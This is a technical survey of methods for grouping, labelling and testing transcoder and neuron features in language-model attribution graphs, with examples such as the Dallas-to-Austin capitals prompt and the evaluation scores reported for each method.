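The program names detectors and concept features after the content word that activates them most. For a "say X" feature, it searches up to seven tokens from the function word for the nearest content word, in a direction that depends on the function word (forward from "is", backward from "of"). This requires a list of 87 English function words. The English version failed on a French prompt about the opposite of "petit", and grouping became reliable only after Birardi and Paulo added French function words and excluded some misleading tokens.

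Because cluster names are single tokens, the method can also split one entity into several clusters. Gemma's tokenizer breaks up "Huckleberry", and the graph for Huckleberry Finn had a 65-feature cluster named "uckleberry" and a 64-feature cluster named "Finn".

### How much of the graph the clusters cover

On the Dallas prompt, the method placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight clusters: "capital", "state", "Texas", "Dallas", "Austin", "Say (capital)", "Say (Texas)" and "Say (Austin)". Unlike ADAG, it put the city and the state in separate clusters. A human-annotated version of the graph on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five clusters.

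| Version | Features grouped | Graph completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 458 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Human annotation | 21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The graph completeness and replacement scores both treat ungrouped features as errors here. Completeness gives a node partial credit for any input that comes from grouped features, while the replacement score counts only influence that flows through grouped features all the way from the input tokens to the output.

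These scores measure how much of the graph the selected features cover, regardless of how an analyst groups them. Randomly shuffling the 458 features among the eight clusters would leave both scores unchanged. The automatic version's higher scores are also unsurprising, because it has about 22 times as many features as the human one. The human version's graph completeness of 0.70 with 21 features is more remarkable. Birardi and Paulo's better evidence for the grouping comes from swapping one entity's clusters for another's, because the result depends on which features have which label.

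Across 82 graphs on four subjects, the method averaged 0.89 for graph completeness and 0.69 for the replacement score. But these graphs typically had 30 to 50 clusters, so they would be much harder to read than the one for Dallas.

The four roles are a simplification too. Birardi and Paulo ran standard clustering algorithms on the signatures of about 8,000 features, and three ways of choosing the number of clusters gave 8, 10 and 13. When they set k-means to four clusters, its agreement with the rules was 0.51, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Single-word detectors formed two distinct groups, which suggests that the default rule for early layers catches a different kind of feature. The exact thresholds seem to matter less. Birardi and Paulo say in their limitations section that nobody has formally tested them, but they report in an appendix that moving any one of the four main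 thresholds by 10% changed the role of at most 1.5% of features.

### Asking a language model to form the groups

Patel and colleagues use a simpler approach, in which they give GPT-5 mini the evidence a person would read and ask it to form the groups. Their main experiments use Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders.

1. **Describe.** For each feature, the language model reads five texts that activate it and the tokens it most promotes and suppresses, then writes a short description, such as "Dallas (city)" or "say capital city".
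2. **Group.** It receives the descriptions of the 50 most influential features, along with the prompt and Gemma's three top predictions. It proposes clusters and may leave features out.
3. **Assign.** It goes through the remaining features in batches of 50 and adds each to an existing cluster or leaves it ungrouped. It can start a new cluster, but only rarely.
4. **Refine.** It drops irrelevant clusters, merges equivalent ones and moves misplaced features.

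The grouping depends heavily on the detailed instructions given to the language model. The model must keep features that promote a word separate from features that represent it, and must never merge features that suppress something with features that represent it. It should leave grammar and punctuation features ungrouped unless the prompt is about them. The right level of detail depends on the prompt. For the Dallas question, the model might merge features for several neighbouring southern states but keep Texas separate. It must also set aside features for other meanings of a word, such as the one for "capital" in the financial sense in the Dallas graph.

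A heavily pruned graph with 40 to 80 features costs about five cents. A graph with about 585 features costs about 60 cents, which is still far cheaper than a researcher's time.

The method works less well on raw neurons than on transcoder features. When Patel and colleagues tried both on 100 capitals prompts, the language model put 60% of the transcoder features into clusters but only 22% of the neurons. On a prompt about Burlington, it found a Vermont cluster among the transcoder features but not among the neurons. This is a disadvantage of relying on descriptions, because a summary of the texts that activate a polysemantic neuron may be useless, while an attribution profile can still show what the neuron does on the prompts being studied.

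### Comparing the groups with human ones

Patel and colleagues compared their clusters with human ones using the 15 human-annotated graphs from circuit-tracer. A language model writes a description of each cluster and then takes two tests. In the feature test, it must pick which of ten feature descriptions belongs to the cluster. In the text test, it must pick the five of ten texts that activate features in the cluster.

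| Grouping | Features grouped | Feature test | Text test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 34 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Language model, top 50 features | 27 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Language model, top 100 features | 49 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Language model, top 200 features | 89 | 81.9% | 81.7% |
| Language model, all features | 208 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | – | 10% | 50% |

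The tests vary in difficulty from row to row because the wrong answers come from the features that a grouping leaves out. Suppose a graph has 585 features, 40 of them about Texas. An annotator puts 34 features into clusters, including five of the Texas features in a Texas cluster. The other 35 Texas features are among the 551 possible wrong answers. With nine wrong answers per question, about 45% of questions on the Texas cluster would include at least one that fits the description as well as the right answer. This could not happen if the annotator had put all 40 Texas features in the cluster.

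The results fit this explanation. The feature score stays between 81% and 83% as the language model goes from the top 50 features to the top 200, with most of the graph still ungrouped. It jumps to 93.4% when the model is given every feature and leaves out only those it judged irrelevant. Easier questions probably account for at least part of the jump. The comparison would be fairer if every grouping were tested with the same wrong answers, such as features that both the human and the language model left out.

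The rows for the top 50 and top 100 features are the closest match to the human annotations, and the language model still leads by about 15 percentage points on the feature test. But this test favours the language model, which formed its clusters by comparing feature descriptions, because the test checks whether a cluster's description matches one of those descriptions. Human annotators may have grouped features for other reasons, such as their position in the graph. The text test doesn't compare descriptions with each other, and both sets of clusters score about 82% on it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human clusters scored slightly higher on the text test, at 72.0% against 70.9% when the language model grouped all the features.

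The evidence therefore suggests that the automatic clusters are about as coherent as the human ones, but it doesn't show that they are better.

### Finding the intermediate step

The capitals questions are a more specific test, because we know which intermediate step to look for. Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts, half about US states and half about other countries, and checked whether the annotated graph had a cluster for the state or country. It did in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the graph contained suitable features but the language model hadn't grouped them. In the third, no such features remained after pruning.

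This is a good result for a method that costs five cents per graph, but it has two weaknesses as evidence. First, GPT-5 mini is given the prompt when it describes features and when it groups them, and it can presumably infer Texas from Dallas without using the features. The instructions say to take cluster names from the feature descriptions, but the model might still give a vague feature about the American South a Texas label because the prompt mentions Dallas. Patel and colleagues partly address this by showing that suppressing the clusters makes the right answer less likely. They could test for it more directly by giving GPT-5 mini the same prompt with features from a different one, and counting how often it still labels a cluster with the expected state.

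Second, finding the cluster doesn't mean that the model answered correctly. Gemma got some of the 97 prompts wrong, so a graph may show the right intermediate step even though the model failed at the next one.

### Addition as a harder case

Patel and colleagues also tried about 200 addition prompts. Earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model adds numbers by two parallel routes, one for the exact last digit and one for the rough size of the answer. Informative clusters would show something like these two routes.

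The language model found almost nothing like it. On "114+405=", it produced clusters for particular digits, for the plus sign, and for "plus" in the sense of "at least". Across all prompts, a second language model judged that 65% of the 1,885 clusters were about surface tokens and 29% were about outputting a number. Only 12 clusters, less than 1%, were about a step in the arithmetic. Yet the clusters scored 87% on the feature test, higher than the human-made clusters scored on the other prompts. A high score on that test therefore shows that a cluster is coherent, but not that it helps explain the model's answer.

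ADAG did better on a similar task. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 two-digit additions in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which took about six hours on four GPUs, and formed 256 clusters. Among the clusters involved in "18 + 24", one matters mainly when a sum is near 40 or 140, and another when a sum is even. Earlier researchers had found the model using rough rules like these for addition. But switching off or doubling any single cluster never changed the model's top answer, so we don't know how much each rule contributes.

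The models and units differ, so the comparison isn't direct, but the type of evidence probably explains much of the difference. A feature that matters when a sum is near 42 may be most active on dates or prices in ordinary text, and a description based on that text will be "numbers". The pattern is much easier to see in the same feature's attributions over 10,000 sums. Arora and colleagues showed this by plotting each cluster's attribution score on a grid, with the first number in the sum along one side and the second along the other.

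Birardi and Paulo tested probe prompting only on two-step factual questions, so we don't know how it would handle addition. The method names every cluster after a token, which would be an obstacle because no token in "18 + 24" means "the sum is even".

### What each method leaves out

The methods also differ in how they set the number of clusters:

| Method | Compares features by | Leaves out | Number of clusters |
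|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG | What drives them and what they promote | Order along a path, and texts outside the dataset | The analyst chooses it |
| Probe prompting | Activations on about five new prompts | Attributions, once it has selected the features | It follows from the rules and names |
| Language model | Written descriptions | Layer, token position and attributions between features | The language model decides |

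None of them uses the graph's connections between features to form clusters. Two features with the same description may feed different parts of the circuit, and merging them would make it look as if a single concept had both effects. Patel and colleagues note that people often trace the connections backwards from the output, which their own method can't do.

The analyst still influences the number of clusters when a program determines it. In probe prompting, the number depends on the thresholds and the list of function words, and with a language model it depends on the instructions. In Patel and colleagues' full version, the refining step alone reduced the average from 11.1 clusters to 8.3.

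We also can't say which method is best overall. Arora and colleagues tested ADAG mainly on neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the other two methods used different dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, and each team chose its own measures of success. Birardi and Paulo compared their clusters with random and high-influence sets of features, but not with clusters from another automatic grouping method. Their swap experiments would work with any method's clusters, so they could serve as a common test.

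### Whether "same role" has one right answer

Some groupings are clearly wrong, such as one that combines neurons promoting "Austin" with neurons suppressing it. But there may be several good groupings of the same features, even for a single prompt. For the analogy "Mexico:Spanish :: US:", the language model made separate clusters for countries, nationalities and languages, while the human annotators used fewer, broader ones. For a prompt about the season after spring, the language model had a cluster called "say summer", while the human annotators had one for seasons and times of year. Both can be accurate, since a feature that promotes "summer" on this prompt may promote other seasons on other prompts.

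The choice of prompts also affects which features appear to play the same role. Birardi and Paulo compared the graph for Dallas with one for Oakland and found that 15 features grouped under "Say (Austin)" in the first were grouped under "Say (Sacramento)" in the second. Four others were under "Texas" in the first and "California" in the second. These features probably have more general roles, such as promoting a state's capital or representing a US state. Each name is right for its own prompt, but an analyst who saw only the Dallas graph might think the model had features specifically for Austin. ADAG is less likely to lead to this mistake because it compares features over the whole set of prompts.

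Across all pairs of US states, 77% of the features that appeared in both graphs stayed in the same cluster, 16% moved to the corresponding cluster for the other state, and 7% moved to an unrelated one. For questions about who wrote a book, 40% moved to an unrelated cluster. Birardi and Paulo think this is mainly because their program matches literary names poorly.

All three methods also put each feature in at most one cluster. This is a problem for polysemantic features, which may need a different cluster on each prompt. Birardi and Paulo argue that a feature needs only one meaning within the family of prompts under study. That is reasonable for questions about capitals, but the clusters may not apply to other prompts.

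The best grouping therefore depends on the analyst's goal. ADAG's "Dallas Texas" cluster may work well for making the model stop answering "Austin". But an analyst who wants to know whether the model works out the state first needs to separate the Dallas neurons from the Texas ones, and could then check whether the Dallas neurons drive the Texas ones.

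## Reading and scoring features with dashboards

People usually start labelling a feature by looking at its dashboard. To make one, software runs the model and its dictionary over a large sample of text and records how active the feature is on each token. According to Hanna and colleagues, the software then sorts the activations into ranges from weak to strong and displays a random selection of passages from each range. Passages from the strongest range are usually the most informative.

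### The panels

Neuronpedia has a dashboard for feature 16272 in layer 15 of a public transcoder for Gemma 2 2B. It is a good example because its panels support different interpretations of the feature.

The passages usually take up most of a dashboard. Shading in them shows how active the feature is on each token, so a reader can see whether it responds to a noun or to the verb after it. Hanna and colleagues show a feature whose shading falls on the ends of plural subjects, such as "The keys on the cabinet".

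A histogram shows how often each strength of activation occurs, and the density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. Feature 16272 has a density of 0.894%, or about 28,000 activations across the dashboard's 24,576 passages of 128 tokens. The 20 top passages would show fewer than one in a thousand of these activations. The density also helps rule out labels. For example, the feature can't simply be a detector for the word "capital", because that word is far rarer than this in ordinary English.

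The next panel lists the output tokens that the feature promotes and suppresses most. The usual calculation multiplies the feature's direction $v_i$ by $W_U$, the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits:

$$p_i = W_U\, v_i$$

Each entry of $p_i$ estimates how much the feature adds to one token's logit per unit of activation. For feature 16272, the top three tokens are forms of "capital", with values from 0.50 to 0.45. But the next tokens, at about 0.40, are " lost", " has" and fragments of words in several languages, so "capital" barely stands out. The list for a feature from a layer-20 SAE on Neuronpedia is much clearer. Its top seven tokens are all forms of "capital", with values from 2.23 to 1.63, while the most suppressed token is at only −0.48. Even this list doesn't show whether the feature concerns cities or money.

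The calculation also covers only the direct path from the feature to the output, so it misses any other effects the feature might have through the ten layers of Gemma 2 2B that come after layer 15. Ablation includes these effects. Marks and colleagues showed their human raters the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated the feature. One feature in Pythia-70M is active on words about women in biographies, and it promotes "husband" and "née". But ablation takes extra runs of the model, and its results depend on the texts chosen for those runs.

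Most dashboards also have an automatic label, which a language model writes from some of the other panels. Feature 16272 has two labels, "words or phrases that begin with capital letters" and "locations". Both could describe the same passages, since place names begin with capital letters, but neither label includes the fact that the feature promotes "capital". If the feature is active on place names and makes the model slightly more likely to write "capital", a researcher studying the Dallas question would want to know both facts.

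Many dashboards also have a box for testing the feature on new text and another for steering the model with it. Readers can use these to check a label instead of only looking for passages that fit it.

### The "Say (capital)" feature on six prompts

Birardi and Paulo's "Say (capital)" feature, from layer 20 of the cross-layer transcoder, looked like a detector for "is" until they tried other prompts. They give these activations for the Dallas prompt and five probe prompts. A dash means the feature had no visible activation anywhere in the prompt.

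| Prompt | Activation |
|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing Dallas is | 3.6 on "is" |
| A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas | – |
| The capital city of Texas is Austin | 26.3 on "is" |
| A state in the United States is Texas | – |
| The primary city serving as the seat of government for a state is the capital city | 17.0 on "as", 20.9 on the next "the", 29.9 on "is", 62.9 on the last "the" |
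| The state in which a city is located is the state containing | – |

The three prompts with no activation are the clearest evidence against the first label, because they all contain "is".

Birardi and Paulo say that every token the feature peaks on comes immediately before "capital", but their data don't quite fit this. In "The capital city of Texas is Austin", the feature is active just before "Austin". It might therefore promote the word "capital", the names of capitals, or something broader that is useful for both. Two more prompts would help distinguish these possibilities. "The money that investors put into a company is its" makes "capital" likely without involving a city, while "The capital of France is" calls for a capital's name.

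The feature is also about 17 times weaker on the Dallas prompt than at its peak. Weak activation may or may not mean the same thing as strong activation to a lesser degree. An analyst who labels a feature from its strongest examples therefore has little evidence that the label applies to a prompt where the feature is barely active.

### Tools for reading features

*Announcing Neuronpedia* traces the format to Anthropic, which published dashboards for its own SAEs. Callum McDougall reproduced them in SAE Vis, which Neuronpedia used to put dashboards online for many models. Each feature has its own web address, so researchers can cite it and others can check it. According to Neuronpedia's guide, *SAE Features*, users can also vote on labels, write their own and discuss them.

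Neuronpedia now lets people search more than 50 million features and other vectors. They can search by the meaning of the labels, or run a text through a model and look up the features it activates most. The second kind of search doesn't depend on the labels. Someone who searches the labels for "capital city" could easily miss feature 16272, but would find it by running a prompt that strongly activates it.

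Circuit-tracer, the library from Hanna and colleagues, puts the dashboard next to the attribution graph. Its interface has four panes:

- the whole graph, with a control for how heavily to prune it;
- the nodes that most affect the selected feature, and those it most affects;
- the selected feature's top passages, its promoted and suppressed tokens, and a field for a label;
- the nodes that the user has pinned, which they can group and label.

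The second pane shows what activated the feature on the prompt under study, which an ordinary dashboard does not. The interface also saves the user's labels and groups in the page's web address, so a program can extract them and run experiments on the same features. Neuronpedia hosts a version that requires no programming.

*CLT-Forge* is for researchers who train their own cross-layer transcoders and so have no ready-made dashboards. The software splits the features between processors and runs a large sample of text, such as 10 million tokens, through them once. It collects statistics and saves the passages that activate each feature most strongly, and can then generate prompts for a language model to label the features. Its visual interface shows the passages and labels alongside the graph. Draye and colleagues intend it as a simpler alternative to Neuronpedia that academic researchers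 can extend more easily.

### How people rated features

Marks and colleagues asked people to read dashboards for neurons and SAE features in Pythia-70M. The raters described each unit and scored how interpretable it was from 0 to 100. Some units were chosen at random, and others were the 30 with the largest estimated effects on a task. The tasks were verb agreement across a relative clause and guessing professions from biographies.

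| Units | Random | Verb agreement | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |
| SAE features | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |

Features scored higher than neurons in every column. Selecting for large effects raised the features' ratings by 10 to 29 points but made little difference to the neurons' ratings. This is encouraging for circuit research, because it suggests that the features an analyst has to read are easier to understand than typical ones. However, the ratings don't show how people would judge neurons taken before the output projection, because most of the neurons in the study were of other kinds.

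Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers, but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They expect that a random sample of people would have given more varied ratings.

Even these raters often labelled features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A rater who does this may still find the feature easy to interpret and give it a high score, so the ratings measure how clear a feature seems, not whether its description is right. This habit may also explain part of the gap between the two tasks. Many features for guessing professions respond to obvious topics or words, such as nursing or female names, while those for verb agreement depend on grammar.

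### Automatic labels

People can't read millions of dashboards, so language models write most labels. In 2023 Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the approach that most later systems follow. An explainer model is given passages with a feature's activations and writes a description of the feature.

A feature's description depends on what the explainer is given. If it gets only the text up to the point where the feature is most active, it tends to describe what came before, which is a poor way to label features that promote a particular next word. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) introduced a method for Neuronpedia that also uses the promoted tokens and is better at identifying these "say X" features. According to Neuronpedia, the method gives the explainer 24 tokens around the strongest activation, the token where it occurs, and the top ten promoted tokens.

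Short labels can still be ambiguous. This newer method gave the label "the" to another feature in the same layer and dictionary as "Say (capital)". The label alone doesn't show whether the feature detects "the" or promotes it, and the Neuronpedia dashboard lists no score for the label.

Labels can also change when a program generates them again. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues list their clusters for the capitals questions in two tables with different labels. Cluster 0 is "western state capitals" in one table and "Montana capitals" in the other, and cluster 13 is "Oklahoma Tulsa" in one and "Ohio Oklahoma" in the other. If the numbers refer to the same clusters, an analyst who saw only one table could easily take "Montana" or "Tulsa" too literally.

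### Scoring a label by simulation

Bills and colleagues also proposed a way to score labels. A second language model, the simulator, reads the label and some text and predicts the feature's activation on each token. The score is usually the correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If $a_t$ is the real activation on token $t$, $\hat a_t$ is the prediction, and bars mark averages, the correlation is

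$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The score is 0.97, even though the label misses one of the two tokens on which the feature is active. Correlation gives most weight to the largest activations, so a label can score well without explaining the weak ones. On the Dallas prompt, "Say (capital)" has an activation of only 3.6, so even an excellent score would be weak evidence that the label explains it.

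### Scoring a label by detection

Detection is simpler because the judge doesn't have to predict numbers. It is given the label and a mixture of passages, and picks out the ones it expects to activate the feature. Patel and colleagues' text test used detection for clusters, with five right answers out of ten.

As in that test, the score depends heavily on the wrong answers, which here are the passages that don't activate the feature. Suppose a feature is active only on mentions of Paris, but its label is "cities". Half of the test passages mention Paris, and the rest are random. If one random passage in 20 mentions some other city, the judge will be right about all the Paris passages and 95% of the others, for an accuracy of 97.5%. If the random passages are replaced with ones about London or Tokyo, the same label will score 50%, no better than guessing. Detection is therefore much more informative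 when the passages that don't activate the feature closely resemble those that do.

Simulation and detection both test whether a label predicts when the feature is active, not whether the feature affects the model's answer.

### Automatic labels against an expert's

Arora and colleagues adapted simulation to attributions, so their labels describe both what drives a cluster and what it promotes. For the inputs, an 8-billion-parameter explainer writes a description from prompts with the most important tokens marked, and a simulator of the same size uses the description to predict each token's share of the attribution. For the outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a description from the cluster's effects on the candidate answers, then predicts those effects from the description.

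They compared the results with descriptions by an expert who saw the same examples. The test used the eight groups of neurons that researchers had made by hand for the Dallas question, six of which match Anthropic's.

| Group | Inputs, expert | Inputs, automatic | Outputs, expert | Outputs, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| Dallas | 0.784 | 0.941 | 0.610 | 0.946 |
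| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
| Say Austin | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

The two were about equal for inputs, with each doing better on four groups. For outputs, the automatic descriptions did better on seven groups and tied on "say Austin".

The comparison favours the automatic labels in two ways. A language model did the scoring, and it may work better with another language model's wording. More importantly, Arora and colleagues generated 20 automatic descriptions for each group and kept the highest-scoring one, while the expert presumably wrote only one. If the scores of individual descriptions had a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 20 would on average score about 0.19 above the mean, enough to explain the automatic labels' whole lead on outputs. The real spread may be smaller, but Arora and colleagues found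 that raising the number of descriptions from 5 to 20 substantially improved the scores for inputs.

Generating many labels and keeping the best is still a sensible way to use a language model. The result supports using automatic labels where an expert's time is scarce, but it doesn't show that a language model understands these neurons better than an expert. A fairer test would choose the best label using one set of prompts and score it on another.

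### Top passages can mislead

The passages that activate a feature most strongly may share an obvious theme that doesn't describe the feature in general. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) demonstrated this in BERT, an older language model. A neuron's top sentences from one dataset often seemed to share a simple concept, but its top sentences from another dataset could suggest a different one. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons.

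"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" traces the illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in each dataset and partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations. Suppose a direction responds to both dates and song lyrics. Its top passages might all contain dates in an encyclopedia and all quote lyrics in a collection of forum posts. An analyst who saw only one set of passages would have a clear label for the direction and no reason to doubt it.

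SAE features may be less prone to this, because training pushes each one to activate on few inputs. But the risk remains, and many public dashboards draw on a single corpus. The dashboards for feature 16272 and the layer-20 "capital" feature both use the Pile. If a researcher is studying how a chatbot responds to medical questions, that corpus may not contain the most relevant passages.

Readers can check whether the theme of the top passages holds at weaker activations by reading passages from the middle of the activation range, and whether it holds in other kinds of text by using a second corpus. *Announcing Neuronpedia* cites misleading top examples as the reason for offering live tests, which run a feature on text the user enters. The most useful texts to try are ones that should activate the feature if its label is wrong.

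### Distant context

Dashboards also encourage what Arora and colleagues call locality bias, the assumption that a feature's role is visible near the token where it is active. To test this, they took 128 random MLP neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found the 20 passages that activated each one most. They then estimated how much of each activation came from each earlier token. The nearest eight tokens explained the activations well only in the first three layers. In later layers, a growing share of the attribution came from tokens further back.

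A list of promoted tokens can also be a poor guide to a neuron. For each next-token prediction in 100 documents, Arora and colleagues found the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the right answer. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. Such a neuron works mainly by passing information to later positions, which the list doesn't show.

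These measurements probably understate how far back the influences reach, since every text was cut to 128 tokens. They also only cover neurons, so SAE features might behave differently.

Long passages partly solve the problem because they include the distant words, but the shading marks only where a feature is active, not which earlier words activated it. Attribution profiles and circuit-tracer's second pane identify those words, but only for prompts the analyst has traced, so neither replaces a broad sample of text. A quick alternative is to paste a passage into the test box, delete earlier sentences one at a time, and see when the activation drops.

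### Features of untrained models

Heap and colleagues raised a more basic doubt in 2025 by training SAEs on transformers with random weights. These models can't do anything useful with language, yet in many settings automatic labels for their features scored about as well as labels for features of trained models. Birardi and Paulo point out that the standard measures of SAE reconstruction could also be similar for the random and trained models.

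Even an untrained transformer starts with a different vector for each token, and every layer adds to that vector instead of replacing it. An SAE can therefore have a feature that activates on "Dallas" and almost nothing else. The label "the word 'Dallas'" will predict that feature's activations very well, although the model has learned nothing about Dallas. So a high average score can reflect patterns in the text as much as anything the model has learned.

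Labels for trained models can still be correct. A trained model needs to recognise words too, and it may also have more abstract features that an average score doesn't distinguish from simple ones. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing scores with those from random models and measuring how abstract the features are. An analyst can check how abstract a single feature is by testing it on a paraphrase. For example, "seat of government" should activate a feature for the idea of a capital city but not a detector for the word "capital".

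Attribution also helps because it selects features for their estimated effect on something the trained model can do. An untrained model can't name state capitals, so there is no such ability for its features to explain. Birardi and Paulo judge a label by the causal effect of its feature. If a feature is labelled "Texas", changing it should alter the answer in a way that changing a comparable random feature does not.

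### What a dashboard can and cannot validate

| Claim | What to check | Does this settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is active on X | Passages from every activation range, and new examples of X | Yes, for the kinds of text tested |
| It is active only on X | Near misses, and whether X is common enough to match the density | Partly, because untested texts may still activate it |
| It promotes the token Y | The promoted tokens, then ablation on several texts | The list covers only direct effects; ablation covers the texts used |
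| The label is accurate | Detection with similar wrong answers, and a label from a second method | Partly, and mostly for strong activations |
| It depends on nearby words | Attributions, or the test box with earlier sentences deleted | Yes, for the passages tested |
| The model learned it in training | Scores for an untrained copy of the model, and paraphrases | No, although these checks can rule out simple word detectors |
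| It caused a particular answer | An intervention on that prompt | Not from the passages, tokens or label |

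## Testing features and clusters by intervention

A feature can have an accurate label and a high attribution score even if the model's answer doesn't depend on it. The score is usually an estimate, and an attribution graph describes a replacement model instead of the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat their graphs as hypotheses and test them by changing features in the original model.

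Researchers don't always test features and clusters by intervention. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an early write-up of the method that sorts features with new prompts, relied on graph scores and on how stable the clusters were across prompts. Birardi and Paulo later added 44,596 interventions, which provide much of the evidence on whether automatic clusters have the effects their labels suggest.

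### Ablation, amplification and swaps

Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero to test whether the answer depends on that feature. Ameisen and colleagues usually set the activation to minus its original value instead. Setting it to zero can be too weak a test, because error terms may carry part of the same concept and ablation leaves them in place. But the stronger change can put the model in an unusual state, so its effect may be larger than the feature's normal contribution.

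Amplification tests whether more of a feature produces more of the behaviour. Patel and colleagues tried both ablation and amplification on the clusters for the intermediate state or country in their capitals prompts. Setting a cluster to zero made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely. Doubling also helped on prompts that Gemma 2 2B had got wrong, so the model may sometimes represent the right state but make too little use of it.

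A swap suppresses the features for one concept and activates those for another. It is the most demanding of these tests because the model must give a particular new answer, predicted in advance. Many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento". When Lindsey and colleagues tried swaps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, they had to activate the new features more strongly when these represented something other than a US state.

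Birardi and Paulo automated the test for Gemma 2 2B. To turn the answer for Oakland into the answer for Dallas, for example, the procedure is:

1. Trace a graph for each prompt and group its features into clusters.
2. Run the model on the Oakland prompt, and subtract twice the recorded contribution of the Oakland, California and Sacramento features. This more than cancels them.
3. Add 20 times the recorded contribution of the Dallas, Texas and Austin features.
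4. Let the model recompute everything downstream and continue the text.
5. Count a success if "Austin" appears in the continuation.

### What the test holds fixed

A test is less informative if it prevents the model from reacting to the change. In "constrained patching", Ameisen and colleagues change what the features write within a chosen range of layers and let the MLP blocks react only after that range. They also hold attention at its recorded weights. Lindsey and colleagues point out that some agreement with the graph is then trivial, because direct effects inside the range can't differ from the predicted ones. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

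Birardi and Paulo let attention change in response to the intervention, which makes a successful swap stronger evidence. But their graphs come from a model with frozen attention, and they think this mismatch may explain some of the failures.

The choice of layer range can also affect the result. For each cluster in their acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues used the range that reduced the answer's logit the most. This helps show what the cluster can do, but a range chosen in advance would probably have a smaller effect.

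### Controls

Adding dozens of features at 20 times their usual strength is a large disturbance. To find out how much of the effect is due to the labels, Birardi and Paulo repeated each swap with three random sets of features. Each set had the same number of features in each layer as the original, but none from the relevant clusters. They tested four subjects: state capitals, authors of books, founders of companies and first names of painters. These are the results at the standard strength, using all the relevant clusters:

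| Subject | Old answer disappears: labelled | Old answer disappears: random | New answer appears: labelled | New answer appears: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Authors | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Founders | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Painters | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

For three of the four subjects, random features removed the old answer more often than the labelled ones did. The disappearance of "Austin" alone is therefore weak evidence for the label "Texas", and the appearance of the predicted new answer is much stronger evidence.

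A swap might also succeed just because it changes the most important features in the graph. To test this, Birardi and Paulo ranked features by influence, regardless of label, and took them from the top until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. This control usually has fewer features than the labelled set, while the random control matches the number of features but not their influence.

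Changing the same features at a different position is another useful control. Lindsey and colleagues studied a couplet that Claude ended with "rabbit". They suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and activated one for "green", testing one token position at a time. The intervention affected the final word only at the line break, where the model seemed to plan the rhyme. General damage to the model would be unlikely to depend so precisely on position.

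Researchers also need to check that the text stays coherent. In a swap from Minnesota to Florida, Gemma began its answer with "Beach", and "Tallahassee" reached a probability of only about 30% three tokens later. In their medical-advice experiments, Arora and colleagues had a language model judge whether each answer was coherent and whether it was harmful. About 5% of answers were incoherent without steering, compared with 0% to 21% with steering, depending on the cluster and steering strength.

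Birardi and Paulo's success rule doesn't check for coherence, and it can count weak effects as successes. They counted one swap between painters as a success although the new name, "Claude", peaked at about 6% and the old one, "Georges", remained dominant. They also used KL divergence to measure how far some interventions moved the output distribution. In 30 observations on state capitals, no swap with a divergence of 12 or more succeeded, while 7 of the 19 with a lower divergence did. A high divergence can therefore be a sign that the model is too disrupted to give the new answer, but a low one doesn't guarantee sensible text.

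### Ablating the capitals clusters in Llama

In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues set each cluster's neurons to zero and recorded how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered the Dallas question. Four of the 25 clusters stand out:

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely token | Next most likely |
|---|---|---|
| None | Austin, 96.5% | – |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7% | Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| "capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% | Oklahoma, 3.2% |
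| "capital city initiation" | Austin, 87.9% | Texas, 9.3% |
| "not[southern capitals]" | Austin, 98.4% | Texas, 1.2% |

These results fit the labels well. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, the model gives more weight to places in other states, including Atlanta at 11.8%. Without the first of the two capital clusters, it names the state instead of its capital. Ablating any of the other 21 clusters doesn't produce these effects and leaves Austin between 94.1% and 96.9%. This comparison is only a rough control because the clusters differ in size and influence.

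"Austin" is still the most likely answer after the "Dallas Texas" cluster is ablated. The cluster may be missing some relevant neurons, or the model may have another way to get from Dallas to Austin. A single ablation can't distinguish these explanations.

The last cluster in the table is inhibitory, meaning that it normally lowers the probability of the answer. Removing it more than doubles the odds of Austin, from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1, but the probability rises only slightly because it is already close to 100%.

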